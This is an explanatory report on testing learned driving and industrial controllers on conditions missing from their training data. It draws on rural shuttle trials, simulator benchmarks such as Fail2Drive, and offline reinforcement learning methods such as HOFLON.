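Between November 2021 and May 2023, the University of Iowa's ADS for Rural America project (ADS means automated driving system) ran a Ford Transit shuttle around a loop of about 48 miles, with a safety driver at the wheel. The loop included a divided highway, small towns, an unmarked paved road and gravel. The team made 80 drives in six phases and improved the map and software as it went. In early 2022, the van drove itself for 39–75% of each full trip (Carney, 2024, *Phase 2 (Two Lane Undivided Highway and On- and Off-ramps) Evaluation Report*). By the last phase, it drove itself for 96–100% of each full trip (Carney, 2024, *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report*).

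Those last percentages overstate the van's independence. Over the 20 drives of the final phase, the safety driver took over 259 times, or about once every 3.7 automated miles. The automated share stayed high because the interruptions were short. Manual driving totalled only about 12 miles, or some 75 metres per takeover. The most common listed reason, with 52 cases, was a turn that the driver judged unsafe because other vehicles were approaching. Unsafe lane changes accounted for 32 takeovers, vehicles parked in the lane for 27, and gravel for only one.

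Local drivers keep to the middle of the gravel road to avoid its loose edges, so the team moved the lane centre on the map about 18 inches to the left (Carney, 2024, *Phase 4 (Unmarked Roads) Evaluation Report*). On the unmarked paved road, the team put virtual speed-limit signs before the curves and slowed the van for a blind hill. The van then drove 99% of the gravel miles by itself. But in those ten drives it met only two oncoming vehicles on the gravel, and the safety driver took over for one of them, a pickup on a hilly S-curve. Two encounters are far too few to judge how well the van passes other vehicles, which is the hard part of driving on a narrow gravel road.

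More local training data would not have solved every problem. The van completed the left turn onto Highway 22, where traffic moves at 55 mph, in only 10 of the 20 final drives, because its lidar often detected approaching cars too late. On another drive, the satellite position became less accurate and the van drifted over the right-hand line onto the rumble strips. The line was easy to see and an onboard Mobileye camera was measuring the drift, but the driving software steered by satellite position and map and did not use that measurement.

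A similar trial in Ohio ran three vans on three routes near the town of Athens, using Apollo, the same driving software as in Iowa. The *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) gives a total of 3,822 miles, 68.3% of them automated, with 726 disengagements, or one every 3.6 automated miles. That rate is almost the same as in Iowa, although the automated share was much lower. The report's published average of 1.34 miles seems to weight every run equally, however short. The counts from the two states are not strictly comparable, because Ohio logged every switch to manual mode and Iowa logged the takeovers that a co-pilot flagged. Still, anyone judging a trial should ask for both the disengagement rate and the automated share.

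In Ohio, the main causes of problems were lost position, missed objects and the behaviour of other road users. Position failures were most common on the hilly, wooded route, where the vans lost satellite signals and the mobile connection that carries position corrections. Object detection caused more trouble on the route through town. In track tests, the software detected cars and adults at about 50 metres, which a vehicle covers in two seconds at 55 mph, and detected truck trailers and children at only about 25 metres.

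The most rural of the three routes had the highest share of automated driving, 71.2%. In both trials, the software performed worse at junctions and in small-town traffic than on empty country roads. A rural operator should therefore collect data in the villages along the route as well as on the roads between them.

### Too little data or bad data

Accurate local data can still have too few examples, such as no night driving. A large dataset can still have wrong labels, such as "car" on half the auto-rickshaws. Collecting more data helps with the first problem but may make the second worse, so the operator should check for each separately.

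| Local data | Looking for gaps | Looking for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Count kilometres, separate roads and seasons for each condition in the ODD | Check sensor alignment and clocks; look for test scenes near training drives |
| Labels | Count examples of every vehicle type that local people can name | Ask experts to relabel a random sample without seeing the old labels |
| Map | Compare it with the road authority's list of roads and recent works | Drive the route by hand and plot the path over the map |
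| Satellite and mobile signal | Log both along the whole route, in each direction | Compare reported positions with surveyed points |

A team can quickly test whether more data would help by training the model on half the local data, then on all of it, and comparing the scores on the same test roads. If the score improves with all the data, collecting more will probably help. A poor score that barely changes suggests bad labels, or a limit in the sensors or model.

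In every batch of 15 images, the Bengaluru team hid five that experts had already labelled, and used them to measure each volunteer's accuracy. About five people labelled each image. The team combined their answers in two ways, by majority vote and by a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable volunteers. The two methods produced about 283,000 and 316,000 boxes from the same images, so even careful checking left some doubt about what the images showed.

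In a smaller audit, if experts check n random labels and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). For example, if they check 300 labels and find no errors, the rate is probably below about 1%. This applies only to the group sampled, so a rare vehicle type needs its own sample of 300 labels.

Local data can also be poor because it is repetitive. Detectors trained on TrafficCAM, another Indian dataset, scored at most 0.39 on Bengaluru images, even though TrafficCAM uses the same kind of camera. The best detector trained on Indian dashcam footage scored 0.46. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to TrafficCAM's small size and limited range of views. Its images fall into fewer than ten tight visual groups, and training and test images share those groups, so scores on its own test set are probably too high.

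In Ohio, a safety driver first drove each route by hand while an operator watched the map and noted errors. They found wrong speed limits and a stop-sign junction that the map showed as having traffic lights. After correcting these, the team repeated the routes in automated mode to find places where the software still failed. They also made some parts of the map deliberately inaccurate. For example, the software could not handle railway crossings, so they changed one to a stop sign, which gave the driver time to take over. This workaround is sensible as long as someone records it, because the changed map no longer shows the railway crossing to the next system that uses it.

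### Finding rare conditions

Suppose that gravel has washed over the pavement on 0.1% of the kilometres in a district. A team that drives 10,000 km at random can expect

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 km

of it, which is 12 minutes of driving at 50 km/h. If the team keeps a fifth for testing, it has 2 km to test on. If a tenth of its driving is at night, it has about 1 km of washed-over road in the dark.

The 10 km of gravel may also include very few separate examples. If the gravel lies in 2 km stretches, the team can expect to encounter about five of them. If the stretches are 5 km long, it can expect about two, and the chance of encountering none is e⁻² ≈ 14%, assuming encounters are independent.

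Driving more at random is a poor solution, because collecting 500 km of washed-over road would take 500,000 km of driving. If maintenance records and local bus drivers point the team to roads where 20% of the distance is washed over, it needs only 500 / 0.2 = 2,500 km. More generally, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes planning routes to cover the missing combinations of conditions in as few kilometres as possible. One trip over wet gravel at dusk can fill several gaps at once. Simulated scenes can add variations, but only of conditions someone already knows about.

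Targeted collection distorts averages, so the team has to correct for it. Suppose the system fails on 5% of washed-over kilometres and 0.1% of the others. In a sample where 20% of the road is washed over, the overall failure rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 1.08%. In the whole district, where 0.1% of the road is washed over, it is 0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.105%. The sample rate is about ten times too high for the district, but an operator who saw only the district rate would miss the 5% failure rate on washed-over road. The operator needs the failure rate for each condition as well as the weighted average.

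Software can help choose which recordings to label. The Bengaluru researchers selected 100,000 of about 400,000 candidate images, favouring crowded scenes and those where several detectors disagreed about what was present. This directs human effort to difficult images, but if every detector misses an unfamiliar cart, they all agree and the image looks easy. A random sample should therefore always go to the labellers too. Selection also cannot add conditions that nobody recorded. These images were all taken between six in the morning and six in the evening, so they cannot show the roads at night.

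### Three remedies and their costs

**Collecting and labelling locally** has the strongest evidence, since no other remedy has shown a gain as large as Bengaluru's. Labelling there was cheap for the size of the dataset because paid experts labelled only about 3,000 images. A detector trained on those images drew the first boxes on the rest, and 565 students corrected the boxes in return for prizes and the chance of an internship. Collecting data with a vehicle costs much more. The Iowa project had a budget of $7 million, according to ADS for Rural America, and the Ohio project cost $13.4 million, including tests of automated trucks, according to TRC Inc., one of its partners. Much of the money went on vehicles and research, so these figures are not the cost of data alone, but the work covered only a 48-mile loop in Iowa and about 42 miles of passenger-van routes in Ohio.

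**Training one broad model on many countries** spreads the cost over every place that uses it. Supporters can point to the growing supply of data. For example, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA covers thousands of cities in 25 countries, though all are in the US and Europe. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes such models as strong at transfer but weak at customisation. Local signs, rules and habits often cause planning errors. Correcting these errors usually takes expensive retraining or labelling, and the model can lose skills it had elsewhere.

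Yoo and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent NVIDIA planning model, on scenes from India and on bad-weather scenes from northern Europe, without retraining it. It misread traffic lights and gave priority to the wrong road users. The paper presents individual examples, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

Developers can give a model local traffic rules instead of collecting more local data, but the rules must match the country. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) tests models that take both images and text on 5,053 questions about driving in six countries. Performance fell sharply when the models received the wrong country's rules or several countries' rules together, because they could not reliably identify which rule applied to the scene. A vehicle's location normally shows which country it is in, so its operator can supply only that country's rules. Drivers' unwritten habits are harder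 to supply. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) argues for tuning models by country, because a defensive style that suits cautious traffic performs much worse among aggressive drivers, and an aggressive style performs much worse among cautious ones.

**Driving without detailed maps** avoids the cost of surveying every lane and the risk that the survey is out of date. The vehicle works out the road layout from its sensors as it goes. The errors in Ohio's maps and the Iowa van's drift when its satellite position failed both support this approach. But a detailed map also helped the Iowa van, which could drive the unmarked paved road earlier than the team had planned because the map showed where the lane was.

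Vehicles that drive without a prebuilt map still need local data. The planners in *Don't Test Where You Trained* predict their own maps from sensor data. On a narrow road in Pittsburgh, planners trained on nearby drives stayed in the lane, while those trained elsewhere planned a path a few decimetres too far left and went off the drivable area. The planners trained nearby had in effect stored the road inside the model, where nobody can inspect or correct it as they could a map.

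Vehicles can, however, depend less on satellites by tracking their movement with their own sensors. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026) compares methods for doing this, and the three it ran on forest and farm roads completed all 14 trips. The lidar method's average error was more than twice as large on those roads as on suburban, industrial and urban routes, so a vehicle would still need something to correct the drift.

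For a van on a fixed rural route, it makes sense to start from the broadest model available, collect local data for tuning and testing, and maintain a map that the vehicle checks against its camera images. An operator covering a whole country cannot afford to survey every lane, so it has more reason to go without detailed maps. It still needs test roads in each kind of district to have evidence that the model works there.

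### Who pays, and who goes without

Companies tend to collect data where they expect passengers. Yoo and colleagues describe an industry that expands one city at a time, collecting data and checking safety before each launch, though there are more than 12,000 cities worldwide. A thinly populated county would bring in few fares to pay for that work. Public money paid for the Iowa trial and much of Ohio's. In Bengaluru, a public research institute used police cameras and student labour. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* leaves open what a country-specific model would cost to develop and maintain, and who should be responsible for it.

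Yoo and colleagues want researchers to pool their datasets in common formats and lasting storage, so that a small collection from one district can add to the others. Pooling would lower the cost for each new place, but someone would have to fund the storage and upkeep for years, which research grants rarely do.

Places without local data may wait longest for driverless services, even where people need them most. Carney, Johnson Kaiser and Ahmad (2023) note that rural residents who cannot drive have difficulty running routine errands and getting to medical appointments. Cars with driver assistance, meanwhile, reach places without local data through ordinary sales and imports, whether or not anyone has tested the software on their roads.

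Collecting local data can also compromise the privacy of the people recorded. The Bengaluru team blurred faces and number plates before releasing its images, but the student volunteers had worked with the unblurred originals. An operator that plans to use volunteers should first blur the images that can still be labelled afterwards, and budget for paid staff to handle the others.

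## Testing a driving system on conditions missing from its training

An operator can test the system before launch on local roads kept out of the training data. A single success rate for all of those roads would be a poor measure, because it depends on the mix of roads as well as on the system. In *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at turns, straight road made up 80–94% of the kilometres in full simulator tests. Every model did far better there than on turns, so an average over all the kilometres would hide many of the failures.

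A success rate averaged over familiar routes doesn't show how a system handles conditions missing from those routes, and testing on more of them only makes the average more precise. For example, *TrajWAM* (2026) reports 166 successes on 220 simulated routes, with a 95% interval of 69–81%. That interval reflects the uncertainty from testing a limited number of routes, but not how the success rate might change on a different kind of road.

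### Comparing matched runs

A better test changes the conditions on purpose and compares each altered run with a familiar run that is otherwise the same. For the delivery van, the procedure could be:

1. List how the new site differs from the training data, using the road survey. The van's list might be night, rain, worn lines, gravel on the road and slow tractors.
2. Define success before the first run, and record crashes, needless stops and correct stops separately.
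3. Run each route in a familiar version and in a version with one change, keeping the road, starting point and traffic the same.
4. Repeat both versions several times.
5. Combine the changes two at a time, and compare each joint drop with the two separate drops.

Five changes, each present or absent, give 32 combinations. The familiar version, the five single changes and the ten pairs make up only 16 of these. The team can test those first, then add any combination of three changes that is common at the site, such as rain at night on worn lines.

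Each test needs to be repeated because even a simulator can give different results for the same test. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one scenario five times with the same traffic settings and got two different outcomes. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged.

Suppose the van completes 90 of 100 familiar routes and 68 of the 100 altered ones. The two totals show a drop of 22 percentage points. Matching the runs gives more detail (all counts are invented):

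| | Altered version succeeds | Altered version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar version succeeds | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| Familiar version fails | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Of the 32 altered routes the van fails, it also fails eight in familiar conditions, so those eight have some other problem. The change in conditions can therefore explain at most 24 of the failures. The same totals could also have come from 32 new failures, 10 new successes and no route that failed both times.

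The two new successes may be due to chance. To check, the team can run the familiar version of every route twice with nothing changed. If a few routes still switch between success and failure, chance could easily explain the two new successes.

Pairing can also make the estimate more precise. With b new failures, c new successes and n pairs, the standard error of the drop is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(26 − 4.84) / 100 ≈ 4.6 percentage points.

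The 95% interval is therefore about 13 to 31 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give about 11 to 33.

The team can also use the pairs to decide which condition to work on first. Suppose it tests each of four changes on 25 routes and finds 3 new failures at night, 2 in rain, 5 on gravel and 14 behind a tractor. More than half of the new failures happen behind the tractor, so the team should start with that condition.

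### Fail2Drive

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built a paired test of this kind in CARLA, an open-source simulator widely used in driving research. The test has 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres in length, on a large map with residential, industrial and rural areas. The familiar route in each pair has a standard CARLA situation or an empty road. The altered route adds one of 17 new types of situation at the same place, in the same traffic.

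The team tested seven learned systems, each with three random seeds. The last two rows of the table show newer systems, whose results come from *AutoAgent0* (2026).

| System | Input | Success on familiar routes (%) | Success on altered routes (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
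| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| TFv6 | Camera, lidar and radar | 93.3 | 70.7 | 24.2 |
| BridgeDrive | Cameras, lidar and radar | 95.0 | 75.0 | 21.1 |

The original seven dropped by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. The team also extended a rule-based program, which reads object positions directly from the simulator, to handle the new situations. Its score fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so nearly all the altered routes could be completed.

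PlanT 2.0 had the best score of the seven systems on familiar routes, but TransFuser++ did better on the altered routes. A buyer who looked only at the familiar-route scores would have chosen the wrong system for a new place. The two newer systems succeeded much more often than the older ones on both kinds of route, but their relative drops were about as large.

Gerstenecker and colleagues sorted the new situations into four groups and analysed the four systems of the original seven that drove well on familiar routes. They used a score that combines the success rate with CARLA's driving score, which is the share of the route completed, reduced for collisions and other infractions. The average relative drops were:

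- **54%** when the system needed an unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road or following pedestrians walking in the lane
- **34%** when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle or layout
- **7%** when it had to slow or stop for something with an unfamiliar appearance, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian
- **about 4%** when it only had to ignore something irrelevant, such as roadworks beside the road.

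Several systems had learned to react to particular cues rather than the obstacle. PlanT 2.0 steered around standard roadworks every time, but its score fell from 100 to 0 when researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ relied on the sign, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. On a fully blocked road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to drive at full speed, so a better camera would not have helped.

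The 54% figure probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. A blocked road is compared with the same road when it is clear, so the altered version is harder as well as less familiar. Replacing a pedestrian with an animal is a better test of unfamiliarity, because the vehicle has to yield in both versions.

Developers have since improved their results on Fail2Drive, but some used its routes to do so. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds driving skills and checks around an existing driving model. With one model, AutoMoT, this raised the success rate over all 200 routes from 64% to 89%, but the team had used 68 of those routes to revise the software. An earlier version, frozen before any revisions for Fail2Drive, reached 82%, which is the better estimate for conditions the developers have not worked on. On the 132 routes left out of the revision, the final version raised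 success from 69% to 95%, so the improvements were not limited to the routes the team had used. An operator should also keep some altered routes back until the final test.

### Finding the point where behaviour changes

Bulat and colleagues vary one measured quantity in small steps to find how large a change causes a drop in performance, which a pair of runs may not show. In one test, they narrowed the gap between two parked cars from 3.64 m to zero and recorded whether each system tried to pass between them and whether it got through without contact.

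TFv6 usually tried to pass when the gap was wider than about 2.8 m, and the width above which it usually got through cleanly was almost the same. BridgeDrive tried at every width, even when the gap was closed, but usually passed cleanly only above 2.9 m. An operator can use such a result, with a margin for error, to set a condition in the operational design domain (ODD), such as keeping the van off roads where parked cars leave less than 3.2 m.

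A driving score can rank a system that crashes above one that stops. When the gap between parked cars was too narrow, SimLingo hit the cars in every run but had an average driving score of 52.2. The systems that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6 because they completed less of the route. Bulat and colleagues instead count a stop as correct when the way is blocked and a clean pass as correct when it is open. They average the two rates, so a system that always stops gets 0.50. Over three sets of tests that included left turns across oncoming traffic, TFv6 scored 0.60, the best of the learned systems, and BridgeDrive scored 0.26. TFv6 stopped every time at a blocked gap between parked cars, but waited in only 6 of 29 cases where the gap in oncoming traffic was too short.

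### Changing several conditions at once

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, changed up to three of five factors at a time: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recorded drives. They trained most of their models on rural scenes in summer, in daylight and dry weather, with cars as the other road users.

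Over all the altered conditions, a simple fully connected network succeeded in 36.9% of runs, a convolutional network in 40.4% and a vision transformer in 57.2%. The transformer succeeded in 84.0–88.5% of runs when it received its input from a large image model that other developers had trained on broad collections of pictures. The best of these image models, BLIP-2, took about 2.4 seconds per decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Another, CLIP, reached 86.4% and took less than a tenth of a second. Giving the transformer 16 consecutive frames instead of one lowered its success rate to 49.2%.

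Among the single changes, moving from a rural to an urban scene reduced success by about 31%, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10%, and moderate rain by about 7%. Seasonal changes reduced it by between about 10% (summer to autumn) and 85% (autumn to spring).

To see whether two changes do more harm together than separately, compare the joint drop with the sum of the single drops:

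interaction = D(A and B) − [D(A) + D(B)].

Two unfamiliar conditions together can lower a driving system's success rate by less than the sum of their separate effects. When the scene changed from country to city and from day to night, the average drop was 28.6%, slightly less than for either change alone and far below their sum of about 62%. One model, a transformer with BLIP-2, succeeded in every run in the country by day, where it was trained. Its success rate was 92.1% in the country at night, 60.6% in the city by day and 84.8% in the city at night, so it drove better in the city after dark than in daylight. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting makes edges easier to see.

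They also report that some changes in conditions cause a larger drop together than the sum of their separate drops, such as an 81% drop for spring to summer combined with day to night. The evidence for this is weaker. The 81% figure must come from a model trained in spring, and the spring model they describe had less data than their main models and the lowest average of the three they trained in different seasons. The 31% drop for day to night alone appears to come mostly from other models, so part of the difference may be due to the model rather than the combination of conditions.

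The same problem affects their estimate of the value of more data. They report that increasing the training set from 5 recorded drives to 14 produced a gain of 11.8 points, but the smaller set came from spring and the larger one from summer. With summer data in both, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%.

An operator therefore cannot calculate the effect of a combination by adding up the effects of single changes, and has to test the combinations common at its site. It also needs longer test runs, because these each lasted less than seven seconds (200 steps at 30 steps per second), which leaves little time for small errors to build up.

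### Comparing two weeks of road trials

Testers can't repeat the same traffic on real roads with only one thing changed. If a self-driving vehicle does worse this week than last week, its software may have become worse or the conditions may have been harder. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) from Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi check how much the conditions changed.

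Their method condenses each 10–15 second recording into 64 numbers that describe the road layout and the movements of the vehicles. A classifier then learns to guess which of two weeks a recording came from, and the team tests it on recordings that it has not seen. If the weeks are alike, it can only guess, and is right half the time. An accuracy of a, with equal numbers of recordings from each week, implies

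difference between the weeks ≥ 2(a − 0.5).

The difference here is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the weeks in the share of any type of scene. With the software version held fixed, the classifier was right 53.3% of the time for two weeks in the same region and 66.5% of the time for two regions in the same week. The difference was therefore at least about 7% between the two weeks and 33% between the two regions.

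A change in conditions may not change performance by the same amount. Suppose U-turns rise from 5% of scenes to 12%, and the van fails in 1% of all other scenes. If it also fails in 1% of U-turns, its overall failure rate stays at 1%. If it fails in 20% of U-turns, the overall rate rises from 1.95% to 3.28%. The classifier could have the same accuracy in both cases.

Statistical significance is even less informative. With about 20,000 test recordings, the method can distinguish an accuracy of 51% from chance, but a difference that small may not matter. In the team's artificial data, a small local change and a large general one had the same p-value of 0.012, although their accuracies were 53% and 65%.

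An accuracy near 50% does not prove that the weeks were alike either. The method uses positions, speeds, sizes and road layout but no camera images, so it could miss a week of rain or faded paint unless the rain or paint changed how people drove.

When the difference is moderate, Lu and colleagues look for the types of scene that became more common. In the second of two weeks, they found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in and temporary changes to the road. They then reweighted the first week's recordings to match the later mix of scenes. If a type of scene makes up 5% of the first week and 12% of the second, each first-week recording of it counts 12/5 = 2.4 times. The reweighted recordings predicted the rate of uncomfortable driving in two later periods to within 1% of the true value.

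The correction works only if the first week contains examples of each type of scene and the system performs equally well in matching scenes. The team does not attempt it when the classifier's accuracy is above about 60%, because the differences are then too widespread. The classifier exceeded that limit on their two regions. Reweighting can therefore help compare weeks in one area, but it cannot replace a trial in a new region.

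### How far the results reach

Gerstenecker and colleagues say their results do not transfer directly to real roads. They argue that success in CARLA is a necessary first step towards real-world robustness but is not enough. Whether it is necessary is debatable, since a system trained on real camera images might fail in CARLA only because the simulated images look different from real ones.

A simulator cannot show how the van's tyres grip loose gravel, or how local drivers react to a hesitant vehicle, unless someone has measured both first. The simulated scenes can also be faulty. Of the 23 roadside objects Bulat and colleagues considered for one test, seven passed every design check but tipped over, rolled away or sank through the road once the simulation started.

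Simulation is still the cheapest and safest way to find out which conditions to test in a real trial. If the van fails behind simulated tractors, the team can stage the same encounter on a closed track, with and without the tractor. The team should also test some situations on the track that the van handled well in simulation, since otherwise it would never discover where the simulator is too easy.

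Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a safety claim, even one based on a real trial, applies only to the conditions tested. In California's disengagement reports, for example, a low rate may reflect easy roads, because developers choose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to state in advance which ability they are measuring, how much driving and which conditions the test will cover, and how they will record events.

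Their rule, taken literally, would prevent any claim about tomorrow, because no two days have identical conditions. An operator has to generalise to some extent, and matched runs help it decide how far. If rain caused 2 new failures in 25 routes and a tractor caused 14, the operator has a better case for driving in slightly heavier rain than for driving near a new type of farm vehicle. Neither result supports a claim about rain and a tractor together.

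For the van, a defensible claim might be that in simulation, this software version completed 68 of 100 rural routes, each with one of four listed changes. The claim doesn't cover snow or the next software version. It also doesn't give a rate of serious crashes, because such crashes are rare. Lin and colleagues note that showing a difference in their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles, far more than any trial on a rural delivery route could provide.

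## Putting a learned controller in charge of a factory process

A delivery van can pull over when its software encounters unfamiliar conditions, but a kiln or a distillation column is harder to stop because material keeps flowing through it and a sudden shutdown can spoil the product or damage equipment. Most industrial processes also already have a working automatic controller, which a learned controller has to outperform.

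### What PID and model predictive control already do

The most common industrial controller is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. It compares a measurement, such as a dryer's temperature, with its target, or setpoint, and calculates a valve setting u from the error e:

u = K_p · e + K_i · ∫e dt + K_d · de/dt.

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller combines three terms, which respond to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model to predict the process over a period ahead. It searches for the sequence of settings with the best predicted result within stated limits, applies the first of them, and repeats the search at the next step. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that PID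 control does not normally guarantee an optimal result, while MPC can optimise within constraints but needs a model.

Reinforcement learning does most of this work during training. The trained policy can turn readings into settings in a single calculation, and it has no explicit limits unless engineers add them.

Replacing a PID controller with a learned policy can easily remove the correction for accumulated error. Suppose a dryer needs its steam valve 50% open to stay at 90°C, and scale in the pipe then cuts the steam flow by 10%. The dryer cools, the accumulated error grows, and the PID controller keeps opening the valve until the temperature returns to 90°C, with the valve about 50 / 0.9 ≈ 56% open. A learned policy that maps each set of readings to a fixed valve setting doesn't track accumulated error, so it may open the valve a little and settle at 88°C.

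IEEE CSS's *A Practitioner’s Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Process Control Applications* lists five requirements for an industrial controller. It should be free of this kind of lasting offset, intelligent, consistent, flexible and nominally stable, meaning that it settles when the plant behaves as expected. The assessment concludes that deep reinforcement learning is unlikely to replace PID or MPC, but may help to tune controllers, advise operators during upsets and manage disturbances such as weather.

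### What changes in a running plant

A factory stays in one place, but the process inside it does not stay the same. The examples in the table are invented.

| Change | Example | Difficulty for a learned controller | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedstock | Limestone arrives wetter than any in the logs | The usual fuel setting leaves the kiln too cool | Measure moisture; log several suppliers |
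| Ambient temperature | A column loses more heat in January | Summer logs contain no similar days | Log a full year before relying on the controller |
| Worn equipment | Scale narrows a steam pipe | The old valve setting delivers less heat | Include the accumulated error among the inputs |
| Drifting sensor | A thermometer reads 3°C low | The controller overheats the product while the error appears to be zero | Compare with a second instrument |
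| Start-up | A reactor heats up from cold | Steady running fills nearly all of the log | Collect and test start-ups separately |

Sensor drift affects learned controllers and PID controllers equally badly, but a learned controller often reads many more sensors, so more of its inputs can drift. Drift also damages the training data. If a technician recalibrated the thermometer in March, a reading of 90°C in February's log represents a different actual temperature from the same reading in April's.

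Wetter limestone can cause either covariate shift or concept shift, depending on the instruments. With a moisture sensor, the controller receives an unfamiliar reading, which is covariate shift. Without one, the readings look normal although the correct fuel setting has changed. This is concept shift, and the controller cannot detect it from its inputs.

### Why offline learning overvalues untried actions

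Offline reinforcement learning spares a plant from experiments on live equipment, but it tends to overvalue actions that the operators never took.

Many methods learn a value Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Each row of the log holds a state s, an action a, the reward r that followed and the next state s′. Training moves the estimate of Q(s, a) towards the Bellman target:

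y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′),

where Q̂ is the current estimate and γ, a number just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The reward and the next state come from the log. The maximum, however, covers every possible next action a′, including actions that appear nowhere in the log, and for those Q̂ is only an extrapolation.

Write the estimate as the true value plus an error, Q̂(s′, a′) = Q(s′, a′) + ε(a′), and let a* be the action that is truly best. The maximum is at least as large as the estimate for a*, so

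max Q̂(s′, a′) ≥ Q(s′, a*) + ε(a*).

If the errors average zero, the right-hand side averages Q(s′, a*), the true best value. The target is therefore too high on average whenever errors sometimes lift another action's estimate above that of a*. This happens even though each estimate is unbiased, because taking the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated.

An overvalued action can distort the values of familiar actions that lead up to it. Suppose a familiar valve setting has an estimated value of 10, which is correct, and an untried setting has an estimate of 18 but a true value of 2. The target for the previous step uses the higher estimate. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, that target is 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, when it should be 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. An action that the operators took often is now overvalued by 7.2, and one step further back the error is still about 6.5.

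A controller that learns by trial would try the untried setting, receive a reward of 2 and lower its estimate. An offline method learns only from logs, so it can't correct the estimate this way, and more logs help only if they include that setting.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from each setting's score based on how far the setting is from the data. If the untried setting is at a distance of 4 and the penalty is 3 per unit, its score falls to 18 − 3 × 4 = 6. The familiar setting has a distance of zero, so it keeps its score of 10 and ranks higher.

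The penalty can also make the controller reject a real improvement. For example, another untried setting at a distance of 2 might have a correct estimate of 14. Its score would be 14 − 3 × 2 = 8, so the controller would reject it. Accepting this setting requires a penalty below 2 per unit, but rejecting the bad setting requires one above 2, so no single penalty can do both.

Implicit Q-learning avoids the problem differently, by using value estimates only for actions in the log. It replaces the maximum with a high expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to higher values. If the logged actions in similar states had values of 4, 6 and 10, the ordinary average would be 6.7 and the 0.9 expectile about 9.1. The expectile can never exceed the highest logged value. The resulting policy copies logged actions, favouring those that turned out better than usual, but may miss good combinations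 that nobody tried.

### HOFLON

Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, tried to use such combinations without straying too far from the logs. Their method is for start-ups and grade changes, in which a plant switches from one product specification to another. Many plants leave these to experienced operators, who are retiring. HOFLON needs a large set of past runs but no simulator, and works as follows:

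1. For each moment in each recorded run, engineers add up the rewards that followed, with less weight on later ones.
2. They fit a model, the critic, to predict this total from the state of the plant and the action taken. Its inputs include the current and accumulated errors.
3. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each pair of state and action into four numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar pairs badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the distance from the data.
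4. During operation, a solver looks for the action with the highest score: critic's value − λ₁ × reconstruction error − λ₂ × (change from the last action)².
5. The controller applies that action, waits for the next reading and repeats the search.

Because the critic learns from recorded totals, its training uses no Bellman target and no maximum over untried actions. The solver does maximize over all possible actions during operation, and the distance penalty is meant to restrain that search. The recorded totals also depend on what the old controller did next, so the critic estimates the value of taking one action and then following the old controller. This may be less than the action could achieve.

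The team tested HOFLON on two simulated plants. In the first, it started up a polymer reactor whose heat-producing reaction can run out of control. In the second, it switched a paper machine from paper of 64 grams per square metre with 7% ash to paper of 102 grams per square metre with 17% ash, while holding moisture at 9%. The logs for each plant came from 100 simulated runs under PI controllers (PID without the derivative term). The table gives average tracking errors over 100 test runs, in scaled units. Lower is better.

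| Quantity | PI controllers | Implicit Q-learning | HOFLON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor: polymer concentration | 0.222 | 0.242 | 0.187 |
| Reactor: temperature | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Paper: weight per square metre | 0.119 | 0.121 | 0.165 |
| Paper: ash | 0.378 | 0.380 | 0.338 |
| Paper: moisture | 0.253 | 0.300 | 0.194 |

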